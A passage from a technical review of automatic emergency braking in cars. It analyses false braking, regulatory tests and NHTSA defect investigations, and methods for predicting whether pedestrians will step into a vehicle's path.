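| Obstacles confirmed | 158 of 159 | 130 of 159 |
| Empty regions wrongly confirmed | 80 of 158 | 24 of 158 |
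| Recall | 0.994 | 0.818 |
| Precision | 0.664 | 0.844 |

At the chosen threshold, the camera missed almost no real obstacles but filtered out only about half of the radar's false targets in this sample. The stricter threshold filtered out 85 percent of the false targets but also rejected nearly one in five real obstacles.

In the evening, precision fell to 0.269. Akula and colleagues attribute the fall to extra edges from street lamps and reflective surfaces. The counts implied by their published figures suggest a different cause:

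| Conditions | Regions with an obstacle | Regions without | Wrongly confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime, staged tests | 63 | 36 | 19 (53%) | 0.768 |
| Daytime, ordinary driving | 82 | 44 | 23 (52%) | 0.779 |
| Evening | 14 | 78 | 38 (49%) | 0.269 |

The camera falsely confirmed obstacles in empty regions at the same rate by day and in the evening. Precision fell in the evening because that sample contained few real obstacles, so false confirmations made up a larger share of all confirmations. Real threats are much rarer still on an ordinary road, but precision there cannot be estimated from this sample because the team selected regions to cover the whole range of edge densities.

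### What the golf cart tests establish

The cart braked for all 33 threats the team staged at 20 to 30 km/h, which included stationary obstacles, cyclists, and pedestrians who crossed or came out from behind parked vehicles. It also braked in all three tests with objects outside its path, and in 29 of another 33 ordinary drives. The team reviewed the recordings of those 29 drives and found a real object in the cart's corridor each time, but an object ahead does not always call for emergency braking.

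The braking rule explains much of this. At 30 km/h, the cart is 3.5 seconds from hitting a stationary object 29 metres away, which is beyond the radar filter's 25-metre limit. At that speed, the cart therefore brakes for any confirmed stationary target between 3 and 25 metres ahead. An ordinary car on a dry road needs about 8.5 metres to stop from 30 km/h. The published rule also doesn't test whether the target is to one side of the path, although the radar measures its sideways position.

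The 36 staged tests show that the sensors, software and brake worked together and that the cart detected the obstacles placed in front of it. They do not show that it could distinguish a threat from something harmless, which is the harder part of the task, because a cart that braked for every object ahead would have had the same results. RESCUE waited until one second before the collision, checked the path, and raised only one false alarm in 70 tests that required no braking.

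Checking only the selected region also saved little time. The edge check took 0.121 ms on that region and 0.706 ms on the whole picture, and a car at 30 km/h travels about 5 millimetres in the 0.6 ms between them. A fairer comparison would be with the detector that the edge check is meant to replace. An image detector that takes 24 to 63 ms would add 20 to 50 centimetres of travel at that speed, which could matter when a person appears very late. But Akula and colleagues did not run a trained detector on their recordings, so they could not compare its speed or errors with those of the edge check. Waiting for three radar updates probably takes far longer than running either the edge check or an image detector. At ten updates a second, as on the V70 prototype, the wait is 200 ms.

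A more basic weakness is that the check relies on edges, which indicate visible texture rather than solidity. Besides the corrugated metal sheet, it rejected the front of a building 3.2 metres away in near darkness. It might also reject a person in plain dark clothes at night, who may produce few edges. Flat patterns cause the opposite error. A zebra crossing produces many edges, and if the radar registers a manhole cover, the pattern on the cover may be enough for the camera to confirm it as an obstacle.

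Stereo images, fitted ground planes and the motion of points are better tests of presence than the edge check because they measure whether something stands above the road. The golf cart already had a suitable sensor, an Intel RealSense D435 depth camera, but the edge check used only image brightness.

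## False braking and why it limits simple detection

The golf cart braked for every threat its team staged, but its rule would have stopped it for almost anything solid ahead. Whether that matters depends on premise 4, that an unneeded stop does far less harm than a missed one. The premise is plainly true for a single stop on a road with no other traffic, because an unneeded stop frightens the driver, while a missed one may kill a pedestrian. It becomes doubtful when another car is close behind or when unneeded stops happen often.

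### What an unneeded stop costs

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed when the one in front brakes for nothing. The following driver brakes just as hard, but only after a reaction time. The gap between the cars then shrinks by:

gap lost = speed lost × reaction time

At 50 km/h, a driver following one second behind is 13.9 metres back. If the car ahead brakes to a stop and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, the follower needs a gap of 20.8 metres to avoid a collision. At 13.9 metres, with both cars braking at 8 m/s², the follower hits the stopped car at about 38 km/h. If the false braking lasts only half a second, the car ahead slows by 14 km/h, the gap shrinks by 6 metres and the cars do not collide. A system that releases the brakes as soon as a false target disappears therefore avoids much of the danger.

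One owner complained that a day-old Tesla Model Y travelling at about 40 mph (64 km/h) braked to a standstill for no apparent reason, and that the car behind nearly hit it (reposted as vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11669845*, 2025). By the formula, a following driver with the same reaction time would have needed a gap of 27 metres.

Hard braking can also hurt the people inside the car. In its investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 93 incidents with alleged injuries and 47 crashes, so at least 46 of the injury reports involved no crash. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11705810* (2025), an owner reported a whiplash effect from a false emergency stop on a residential street at night. These are drivers' allegations and may be unverified.

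False braking also changes how people use the system. In *NHTSA Complaint #11471539*, a driver switched off cruise control after their Tesla braked sharply three times within 20 minutes on an open road. Switching off emergency braking in the same way removes its whole benefit, including the rare stop that would have saved someone. Drivers who leave it on may learn to press the accelerator whenever the car brakes unexpectedly, and could then override a stop for a real pedestrian.

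### Why rare collisions demand very few false alarms

RESCUE, the French prototype that combined stereo cameras with a laser scanner, produced two false braking requests in 737 km on public roads, or 2.7 per 1,000 km. At that rate, a car driven 15,000 km a year would brake falsely about 40 times a year. Its developers thought ordinary drivers would need a rate a thousand times lower, which is about one false braking in 25 years at the same annual distance.

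Two false alarms, both in the 140 km driven in towns, are too few to establish a precise rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 10 per 1,000 km. To be 95 percent confident that a system brakes falsely no more than once in 25 years, a team would have to drive about 1.1 million km without a false alarm. Even then, a million such cars could make up to 40,000 false stops a year, or about 110 a day.

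Real emergencies are so rare that a detector can find nearly all of them and still be wrong most of the time it brakes. Suppose that a car meets 100,000 objects a year that its software might mistake for a threat, and that a collision really threatens once in ten years. The detector has a recall of 99 percent. With these invented numbers, its precision depends almost entirely on how often it misjudges a harmless object:

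| Harmless objects misjudged | False stops in ten years | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 91% |

Raising recall from 99 to 100 percent would barely change any figure in the table. Correctly classifying 99.99 percent of harmless objects would be an excellent result in most image recognition tests, but a detector with that accuracy makes a hundred false stops for each real one.

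By the expected-cost formula, those hundred stops could still be worthwhile if a missed stop does more than about a hundred times as much harm as a false one. But the formula assumes that the driver leaves the system on. This driver experiences ten false stops a year and, in most years, no real one, so they never see evidence that the system is useful. Premise 4 can therefore be right about the harm done by each stop and still lead to the wrong design.

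### What fools presence detection

American Honda's 2024 response to the CR-V and Accord investigation reprints the regulator's questions, which indicate where engineers expect false targets. NHTSA asked whether each incident happened near an overpass, a construction plate, debris or traffic cones. It also asked how the system handles false targets, what false-positive rate its specification allows, and whether other cars' radars interfere with it. Honda supplied its incident data in confidential files.

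Bridges can cause false braking because many car radars measure height poorly or not at all. Suppose a radar is mounted half a metre above the road and its beam spreads 5 degrees above the horizontal. A bridge with its underside 5 metres up stays in the beam until the car is 51 metres away. Until then, its echo may resemble that of a lorry parked across the lane. At 50 km/h, the car needs only 19 metres to stop, so it can wait until the bridge has left the beam before deciding whether to brake. At 110 km/h it needs about 74 metres, so it has to decide while the bridge is still in the beam.

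Manhole covers and steel plates are too thin for many sensors to measure. A plate 25 millimetres thick is less than one pixel high at 24 metres in the earlier example camera.

A system can correctly detect a car parked on a bend and still wrongly predict a collision with it. Suppose the road curves with a radius of 100 metres and a parked car stands 28 metres straight ahead of the point where the bend begins. By that distance, the road has moved 3.9 metres to the side, so a driver who follows it will miss the parked car. But until the driver turns the wheel, a system that assumes a constant turning rate predicts a collision.

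Spray behind a lorry can reflect lidar pulses and produce a cluster of points where there is no solid object. Shadows do not affect radar or lidar, but they can look like objects in camera images. In the Tesla investigation, many drivers reported false braking on fast, sunny roads with shadows across them.

### Ignoring whatever stands still

Radar measures closing speed, which gives software a simple way to remove many of these false targets. Every stationary object straight ahead approaches at the car's own speed, so the software can subtract that speed from the closing speed and discard any object for which the difference is near zero. This removes bridges, signs, manhole covers and steel plates without identifying them. The method suited early adaptive cruise control, which mainly had to follow moving cars. Some systems kept a stopped object if the radar had already tracked it while it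 was moving.

The same filter removes stopped cars that the radar has never detected in motion. In January 2018, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance on hit a fire engine that had stopped on a motorway in Culver City, California. The vehicle ahead had changed lanes a few seconds earlier, leaving the fire engine directly in front of the Tesla. The driver was not paying attention, and automatic emergency braking did not slow the car. A filter against stationary objects would produce this kind of miss, though the crash alone does not prove that it was the cause.

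Pedestrians are also easy to miss this way. A person crossing at 1.4 metres per second on a collision course with a car at 50 km/h is walking almost at right angles to the radar beam, so their walking adds only 0.14 metres per second (about 0.5 km/h) to the closing speed. A filter that discards everything within 1 km/h of standing still would discard the echo from their torso. Their swinging arms and legs move faster and may still register, but those echoes are weaker.

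Designers can avoid these misses by treating a stationary radar target as doubtful instead of discarding it. The system then brakes only if another measurement supports the target. In many cars, a camera has to recognise a vehicle or a person in the same place. Emergency braking systems came to identify objects partly because radar could not tell a bridge from a stopped lorry.

### Two tests in the US rule

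The 2024 US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, includes two tests in which the car must not brake significantly. In the first, a car travelling at 80 km/h approaches a steel plate in its lane that is 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the second, the car drives between two stationary test vehicles 4.5 metres apart in the lanes to its left and right.

The driver releases the accelerator when a collision warning sounds or 2.1 seconds before reaching the plate or vehicles, whichever comes first. In some runs, the driver also brakes, starting 1.1 seconds before reaching them. The system fails if it adds more than 0.25 g of deceleration (about 2.5 m/s²) to whatever the driver's braking produces.

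Both vehicles are real, solid obstacles, so driving between them tests how accurately the system locates obstacles. A car 2 metres wide has 1.25 metres of clearance on each side. At 80 km/h, it travels 47 metres in 2.1 seconds. At that distance, an error of about 1.5 degrees in direction would make the system place one of the vehicles in the car's path, even if it correctly labelled that vehicle as a car.

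Consumer Reports wanted no false braking at all in these tests, because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and it could distract the driver. NHTSA replied that braking below 0.25 g is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash. The gap formula supports the second point, since one second of braking at 0.25 g shortens the gap to a following driver with a 1.5-second reaction time by less than 4 metres.

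Manufacturers and their suppliers objected to the two tests. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, argued that a company could program a car to pass any specific test, and that current sensors no longer had the weaknesses these tests were meant to find. Volkswagen and Hyundai doubted that the scenarios resembled real driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, and MEMA, a suppliers' association, said that two scenarios could not show whether a system brakes falsely on the road and would only add to the cost of testing.

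NHTSA agreed that the tests cover only a small part of the problem but kept them as a minimum. Drivers encounter steel plates at roadworks and rows of parked cars in towns, and the agency wanted to stop old faults from returning in new designs. Porsche had suggested using the scenarios in a United Nations regulation, which include curved roads and turns. NHTSA accepted that these were relevant but did not add them. It also warned that a vehicle with excessive false braking may have a safety defect even if it passes both tests.

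The objectors were right that passing the test is weak evidence about the rate of false braking. A system that brakes falsely at one steel plate in fifty has a 98 percent chance of passing a single run. A test on two known scenarios can reveal a gross fault, but it cannot distinguish a system that stops falsely once a year from one that does so once every 25 years.

Records from cars on the road could show whether emergency braking was justified. NHTSA considered requiring cars to store data whenever emergency braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. The supplier Bosch replied that a recorder cannot determine whether the decision to brake was reasonable given what the sensors measured. Volkswagen said that judging a stop would usually require camera images, which most current cars cannot store. NHTSA dropped the idea, along with an alternative under which manufacturers would have documented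 their precautions against false braking.

False braking has since become an issue again. Carmakers petitioned a federal appeals court to review the rule (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025). In November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving them more time to comply. According to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency also asked for comments and performance data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. It also asked whether the rule's requirements are practicable. The docket, NHTSA-2026-2476, is to accept comments for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

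### Complaints and investigations

Without such records, the main public evidence comes from defect investigations. NHTSA begins with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Four cases show the scale of the reports:

| Vehicles | Number of cars | Reports | Crashes | Injury incidents | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V (2017–2022) and Accord (2018–2022) | about 3 million | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | 93 | Engineering analysis opened April 2024 |
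| Honda Insight (2019–2022) and Passport (2019–2023) | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 | Engineering analysis opened January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas (2018–2019) | 156,376 | 264 | 2 | 8 | Engineering analysis of 2019 cars opened December 2024 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (2021–2022) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 | Closed June 2026 without action by Tesla |

The crash and injury totals for the CR-V and Accord include both reports from Honda and complaints to the regulator. Of the 1,294 complaints, 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* says the case began in 2022 with about 1.7 million cars. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers the smaller Honda case and gives three injury incidents in its table but two in its text.

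Honda told the regulator that some customers may have misunderstood the system and its limits, and Volkswagen gave the same explanation, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). Many owners of both makes said that dealers either could not reproduce the fault or called the braking normal. Misunderstanding probably explains some complaints, since a driver who is about to steer around a parked car may not realise why the system reacted. It is a weaker explanation for why the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 model was in line with the others. The engineering analysis covers only the 2019 cars, and a CarComplaints listing, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, gives its status as pending, with no recall.

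The Tesla case concerned cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) distinguishes from automatic emergency braking. It is still informative because the cars slowed for obstacles that were not there, typically losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speeds. By the gap formula, if a car loses 20 mph, the gap to a follower with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds shrinks by about 13 metres, less than half of a one-second gap at 70 mph. This helps explain why none of the 25,900 reports included a crash.

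When NHTSA closed the case, it cited a low demonstrated hazard and a steep fall in reports, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It added that it had not ruled out a defect. Tesla had issued software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. But complaints also rose and fell with publicity, including news of a 2021 recall of some Teslas over false emergency braking, so the decline may overstate the improvement.

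Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake falsely. If each car braked falsely once every 25 years on average, nearly one in five would do so within five years. The Atlas figures amount to 1.7 reports per 1,000 cars. Either these cars brake falsely far less often than once every 25 years, or most drivers never report it. Crashes probably make up a larger share of reports than of false braking events, because a driver who has been hit from behind has more reason to complain than one who was only startled.

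### What identification removes, and what else would

Identification can remove false targets that do not look like road users, such as a bridge or a manhole cover, but not a real car or person that the system has wrongly placed in the vehicle's path. It would probably have prevented only one of RESCUE's three false alarms, the phantom object on a slope.

Other filters work on different errors:

| False target | Identification | Measuring height | Confirmation over time | Braking later |
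|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge or overhead sign | removes most | removes most | little effect | helps at low speed |
| Manhole cover or steel plate | removes most | works if the sensor is precise enough | little effect | little effect |
| Spray or a stray echo | removes most | unreliable | removes brief ones | removes brief ones |
| Shadow on the road | removes many | removes most | little effect | some effect |
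| Parked car on a bend | no effect | no effect | little effect | removes many |
| Person waiting at the kerb | no effect | no effect | little effect | removes many |

Measuring height comes closest to replacing identification. A bridge is overhead and a shadow is flat, and the car can measure this without identifying either one. This supports premise 2 if the car has a sensor that measures height accurately enough at the distance where it must decide whether to brake.

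A second sensor reduces false braking to the extent that its errors differ from the first sensor's. Suppose a radar and a camera each report a false target for one harmless object in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both report a false target for only one object in a million. If the camera also reports one in ten of the radar's false targets, both are wrong for one object in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The golf cart's edge check did much worse, confirming about half of the empty regions. Requiring both sensors to agree also lowers recall. If each sensor independently detects 97 percent of real obstacles, both detect only 94 percent.

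The Tesla reports give some support for using more than one kind of sensor. NHTSA found that the complaints and field data partly coincided with the company's switch from radar and camera to camera alone in mid-2021. A shadow would not have produced a radar echo. But Tesla addressed the problem with software, and the number of reports fell, so a second sensor may not be the only remedy.

Braking later works well for avoiding false braking at parked cars on bends, because the driver soon turns the wheel and the predicted path moves away from them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation used a similar argument against the rule's requirement that cars avoid all contact with a pedestrian dummy. It proposed requiring full avoidance at speeds up to 30 km/h and, at higher speeds, allowing an impact at up to 25 km/h, so the system could be more certain before braking. For a car at 50 km/h braking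 at 8 m/s², this allows braking to start 3 metres later, which gives the software another 0.22 seconds, or about six more camera images.

Delaying braking to filter out false alarms means the car can hit a real pedestrian. The Alliance estimated the risk of serious injury under its proposal at well below 10 percent. That looks too low for older people, since the injury curves by Haus give a 70-year-old a 21 percent risk at only 17 km/h. NHTSA rejected the proposal because it considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed. Uber's self-driving test cars also used a delay, suppressing hard braking for one second while the software checked the hazard.

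Identification can reduce false braking without such a delay, but if the car requires it before braking, it will fail to brake for obstacles it does not recognise. If a detector recognises 95 percent of pedestrians, the absence of a label is good evidence that an object is not a pedestrian, but the object could still be a fallen sofa, which the detector has no label for. A better design would use a label to speed up the decision without requiring one. The car could brake for a recognised pedestrian after two or three pictures that agree, and for an unidentified object only after more pictures and a measurement showing that it stands well above the road.

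Even when the sensors measure a person correctly and the system labels them correctly, it can still brake falsely for someone waiting at the kerb. Braking is unnecessary in this case only because the person is going to stay where they are.

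## Predicting whether a person will step into the path

An emergency brake that reacted only to people already in the vehicle's path would never stop for someone waiting at the kerb, but at most town speeds it would brake too late for someone walking into the road.

### How long a person is in the path before impact

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives straight ahead at a constant speed, and a person walks towards its path at right angles, at 1.4 metres per second. If neither changes speed, the middle of the bumper will hit the person. If we treat the person as a point, they enter the path 0.9 metres from where the car will hit them, so they are in the path for 0.9 / 1.4, or 0.64 seconds, before impact.

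At speed v, the car is then 0.64v metres away, and it needs vt + v²/2a to stop. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed from which it can stop in time:

v = 2a × (0.64 − t)

With a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, this is about 25 km/h. With a delay of half a second, it is about 8 km/h. The result also depends on which part of the car would hit the person:

| Point of impact | Time in the path | Highest speed, 0.2 s delay | Highest speed, 0.5 s delay |
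|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way across the car | 0.32 s | 7 km/h | cannot stop |
| Middle | 0.64 s | 25 km/h | 8 km/h |
| Far edge | 1.29 s | 62 km/h | 45 km/h |

A child running at 10 km/h towards the middle of the car is also in the path for only 0.32 seconds before being hit. Late braking still reduces the harm, but not by much at higher speeds. If a car at 50 km/h starts braking 0.2 seconds after the walker enters its path, the middle of the bumper hits them at about 35 km/h.

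To stop a car from 50 km/h with a half-second delay, the system has to decide to brake 1.4 seconds before the predicted collision. At that point, the pedestrian is 1.9 metres from the car's centre line and still a metre outside its path. Earlier systems could judge whether a collision would occur only for pedestrians within the car's width, so Hayashi and colleagues extended this judgement to pedestrians outside it for Toyota.

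Widening the path by a metre on each side would include this walker, but also everyone standing within a metre of the original path. The system needs a way to distinguish people about to enter the path from those who are not.

### Extending the motion in a straight line

The simplest prediction assumes that the person will keep their present speed and direction. Let x be their sideways distance from the car's centre line, u their walking speed towards it, and T the time to collision:

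sideways position when the car arrives = x − uT

The system predicts a collision if the result is within 0.9 metres of the centre line. Someone 2.8 metres to the side and two seconds ahead will be on the centre line when the car arrives. Someone 4.5 metres to the side will still be 1.7 metres from it, so the car will pass in front of them. The calculation requires tracking to measure u, but it does not require a label.

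*SANDO*, a robot navigation method, works this way. Its tracker receives only the centre of each moving cluster of points, with no indication of what the cluster is. The method estimates acceleration while tracking an object but leaves it out when predicting. *SANDO* (2026) explains that the effect of an acceleration error grows faster with the prediction time t. An error δv in the speed shifts the predicted position by δv × t, while an error δa in the acceleration shifts it by ½ × δa × t².

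After 0.3 seconds of tracking, the estimate of a person's speed is typically off by 0.3 metres per second, which puts their predicted position off by about 40 centimetres after 1.4 seconds. An acceleration error of 1 m/s² would add another metre. So a straight line is often a better guess than a curve fitted to noisy measurements, even though people speed up and slow down.

Smoothing the measurements reduces noise but makes the estimate lag behind the person's actual movement. Hayashi and colleagues found that their radar's existing filter, designed for both vehicles and pedestrians, registered a fast walker's sideways movement too late, so they designed a new one based on how pedestrians typically move. The straight-line rule doesn't require classifying the object, but knowing it was a pedestrian helped them measure its motion faster.

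A system can also limit the effect of a wrong prediction by braking in stages. The simulated system in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) projects each road user's current motion, including any turning and acceleration, up to five seconds ahead. It brakes moderately when the time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds and fully when it falls below 0.6 seconds. If a pedestrian stops between those two moments, the car has slowed only moderately.

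### Adding a probability to the braking rule

A straight-line prediction gives one position, but the person could end up anywhere around it. Schratter, Bouton and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions*, published a braking rule that allows for this uncertainty. For each pedestrian, it works as follows:

1. The software predicts a spread of possible future positions from the person's present position and velocity.
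2. It calculates the probability of a collision as the share of those positions that overlap the car's future positions.
3. If the probability is above 0.5, it divides the time the car needs to brake by the time to collision.
4. If that ratio is above 0.99, the car makes an emergency stop.

If the car needs 1.2 seconds to brake and the collision is two seconds away, the ratio of braking time to time to collision is 0.6 and the car continues. When the time to collision falls to 1.2 seconds, the ratio reaches 1 and the car brakes. Waiting almost until the last moment gives the person time to stop and the software time to improve its estimate.

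The probability threshold acts like a margin around the path. Suppose the predicted position has a typical error of 40 centimetres and the errors follow a bell curve. With a threshold of 50 percent, the car brakes if the best estimate puts the person inside the path. With a threshold of 1 percent, it also brakes for anyone predicted to be up to about 90 centimetres outside it. Unlike a fixed margin, this one shrinks as the collision approaches and the prediction becomes more certain.

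The expected-cost formula gives a threshold of 0.5 only if an unneeded stop does as much harm as a needed one prevents. Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping unnecessarily, so a threshold that high makes sense only as a way to keep unneeded stops rare.

The researchers tested the rule in simulation, using pedestrian scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. The car travelled at 50 km/h and could brake at 10 m/s², with a delay of 0.2 seconds for tracking and another 0.2 for the brakes. Four types of scenario would have ended in a collision without braking. In three of them the pedestrian was in plain view, and the car braked in all three. It did not brake for pedestrians who were 0.9 metres to the left or right as it passed, or for an obstacle with nobody behind it.

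Across all runs, the emergency brake made 24 emergency stops and had three collisions. In the fourth collision scenario, it could not avoid hitting a child who walked out from behind an obstacle. In Schratter and colleagues' tests, emergency braking on its own never braked when no collision threatened, although they describe it as prone to unnecessary braking. However, the tests included only three harmless scenarios, and in none did a person walk up to the kerb and stop.

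### The walker who stops at the kerb

If the kerb is one metre outside the path of a car travelling at 50 km/h, a person walking towards the road reaches it 1.4 seconds before the predicted collision, just when the system has to decide whether to brake. Until then, someone about to stop may have moved exactly like someone about to cross, so extrapolating their movement in a straight line predicts a collision for both.

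Schulz (2015), in *Pedestrian Intention Recognition using Latent dynamic Conditional Random Fields*, writes that because people can stop or turn suddenly, existing systems were designed to brake cautiously. This limited false activations but also reduced some of the systems' benefit.

A person's body may show that they are slowing down before their position does. *Will the Pedestrian Cross?* (Keller and Gavrila, 2014) compared two methods that used only position with two that also measured how each part of the person's image was moving. All four predicted steady walking about equally well. When people stopped, the two methods that used body movement predicted their position 10 to 50 centimetres more accurately, up to 0.77 seconds ahead. In an earlier experiment, described in *Will the pedestrian cross? Probabilistic path prediction based on learned motion features*, human observers distinguished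 walking from stopping more accurately than any of the software.

*Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes a model that treats a pedestrian as switching between walking and standing. It predicts the switch from whether the person's head has turned towards the car, how close the person and the car would come if both carried on, and how far the person is from the kerb. A model based on position alone detects the switch only after the person has begun to slow down.

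They tested it on 58 recordings of four men at eight locations. When predicting one second ahead, the model was up to 39 centimetres more accurate than the same model without the clues. They note that an error of 30 centimetres can be enough to misjudge whether a person will be in the car's path.

The benefit was uneven. Their published scores show how much probability each model gave to the place where the person actually was one second later. For people on a collision course with the car:

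| What the person did | Probability with clues, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Saw the car and stopped | 2.5 times as high |
| Did not see the car and crossed | 0.86 times as high |
| Saw the car and crossed anyway | 0.46 times as high |

The clues improved the prediction when the person stopped and braking would have been unnecessary. They made it slightly worse for people who crossed without seeing the car, and much worse for those who saw it and crossed anyway. In an emergency braking system, they would therefore mainly reduce false braking, but could also make the car fail to brake more often when it should.

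Kooij and colleagues treated pedestrians who saw the car and crossed anyway as anomalies, and left them out of the training data. They suggest that the system could take a low probability as a sign of unusual behaviour and fall back on a simpler model. But such behaviour may not be rare. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) reports that pedestrians often make eye contact with a driver or wait for a signal before they cross, and then expect the driver to slow down. Someone who has looked at the car may therefore be relying on it to brake.

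The clues also took time to compute. On a desktop computer of the period, a basic Kalman filter needed 60 milliseconds (ms) per picture, including detection. The model with all three clues needed 200 ms, and one of Keller and Gavrila's body-movement methods needed 670 ms. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.9 metres during the extra 140 ms and 8.5 metres during the extra 610 ms. Current hardware is faster, but braking is still delayed if it has to wait for the more elaborate prediction. The car can instead act on the straight-line prediction and use the clues only if they are ready in time.

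### What better prediction gains in one to two seconds

When people are walking steadily, a straight line leaves little room for improvement. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) separates the error in the assumed motion from the error in measuring where people are. It uses two recorded scenes, Zara01 and Hotel, and predicts positions in two ways. One extends people's annotated positions in a straight line, and the other extends the positions that a single camera measured, smoothed with a Kalman filter:

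| Scene and horizon | From annotated positions | From camera measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Zara01, 1.2 s | 0.20 m | 1.00 m |
| Zara01, 2.0 s | 0.39 m | 1.46 m |
| Hotel, 2.0 s | 0.50 m | 2.06 m |

A better motion model could remove only the error caused by people departing from a straight line, which the annotated positions show. If the errors in measurement and motion are unrelated, a perfect motion model would reduce the 1.00-metre error at 1.2 seconds only to 0.98 metres. The researchers therefore decided against training a more elaborate predictor. Measuring the person's position more precisely would reduce the error far more.

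This result depends on the sensor. Kooij and colleagues used a stereo camera, and replacing its position measurements with hand-labelled ones made no notable difference to their predictions. With sensors that accurate, the remaining error comes mainly from people changing their movement. The averages in the table also obscure the rare cases in which a person suddenly stops or turns, where straight-line prediction is least accurate.

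Adding information about traffic seems to help most in such cases. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) trained neural networks on pedestrians filmed by drone at a junction in Aachen, Germany. One network received only the person's past positions, while another also received the time to collision with up to nine vehicles and whether the person was in one of four crossing areas.

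The extra information reduced the average error 2.4 seconds ahead from 50.3 to 49.1 centimetres, which is too little to matter for braking. The number of predictions that were off by more than a metre on average over the 2.4 seconds fell by a third, but the number that were off by more than a metre at the end fell by only 6 percent. These gains were measured at a single junction and against a trained network, so they do not show the improvement over a straight-line prediction.

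### Deciding three or four seconds ahead

A car must decide earlier if it is to brake gently. From 50 km/h, braking at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay requires 2.8 seconds' notice, twice as much as emergency braking. That far ahead, a person's motion is a much weaker indication of whether they will step into the path.

Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, measured this on dashboard recordings from Toronto. They compared people who later crossed in front of the car with people who did not:

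| Four seconds before the event | Crossed | Did not cross |
|---|---|---|
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% |
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% |

Movement towards the road separated the two groups clearly only in the last two seconds. Most of the existing methods illustrated were right one to two seconds ahead but wrong at three to four. The new method prompts a large vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to check a list of clues, such as head direction, traffic lights and other people crossing. The method then combines the model's answer with a prediction based on motion. It was more accurate than the earlier methods at three and four seconds.

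Vinkestijn and You argue that a vehicle must predict two to four seconds ahead whether a pedestrian will step into its path, partly because a surprised driver takes 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h. They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before. An automatic brake doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait until the last two seconds, when the pedestrian's motion helps predict whether they will step out.

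Even a useful clue is weak evidence for an emergency stop. In the Toronto data, a head turned to the road was about twice as common among people who crossed. If one in a hundred people near the kerb will step in front of the car, a turned head raises that probability to about 2 percent. Looking at the road can also mean that a person will wait. In a prediction made four seconds ahead, it suggests a plan to cross, but in Kooij and colleagues' model, a person who has seen a car that is close and on a collision course is more likely to wait.

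Errors in predicting intentions also add up. In simulations for *VLM-VPI* (2026), another system based on a vision-language model, the car braked unnecessarily for 3 of 108 pedestrians who were going to let it pass. At that rate, a real car that met ten such pedestrians a day would brake unnecessarily about 100 times a year. That might be tolerable if the car only slowed slightly, but not if it made emergency stops.

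### A person hidden behind a parked car

None of these methods can predict the movement of someone the sensors have not yet detected. Searching the gaps between parked cars helps the system detect a person as soon as they appear, and radar sometimes detects someone the camera cannot see. Otherwise, the time available to brake depends on how far the person has to go from where they were hidden to the point of impact.

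Suppose the car passes a row of parked cars with one metre between them and its own side. A person who comes out has 1.9 metres to cover before reaching the middle of the car's path. The highest speeds from which the car can stop, at 8 m/s², are:

| Person | Time in view | Highest speed, 0.5 s delay | Highest speed, 0.72 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1.4 m/s | 1.36 s | 49 km/h | 37 km/h |
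| Running at 10 km/h | 0.68 s | 11 km/h | cannot stop |

The longer delay allows 0.3 seconds to confirm the person and measure their speed. Driving half a metre farther from the parked cars would keep a running child in view for another 0.18 seconds. With a half-second delay, that nearly doubles the highest speed from which the car can stop in time, from 11 to 21 km/h. Without the extra distance, the car has to slow down before anyone appears.

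Schratter and colleagues tested this by adding a planner that controls the car's speed. When an obstacle blocks the view, the planner assumes that a pedestrian might be at any of the hidden positions and weighs the risk of a collision against the cost of driving slowly. It brakes at no more than 4 m/s², and the emergency brake takes over if a collision becomes imminent:

| | Collisions | Emergency stops | Average speed |
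|---|---|---|---|
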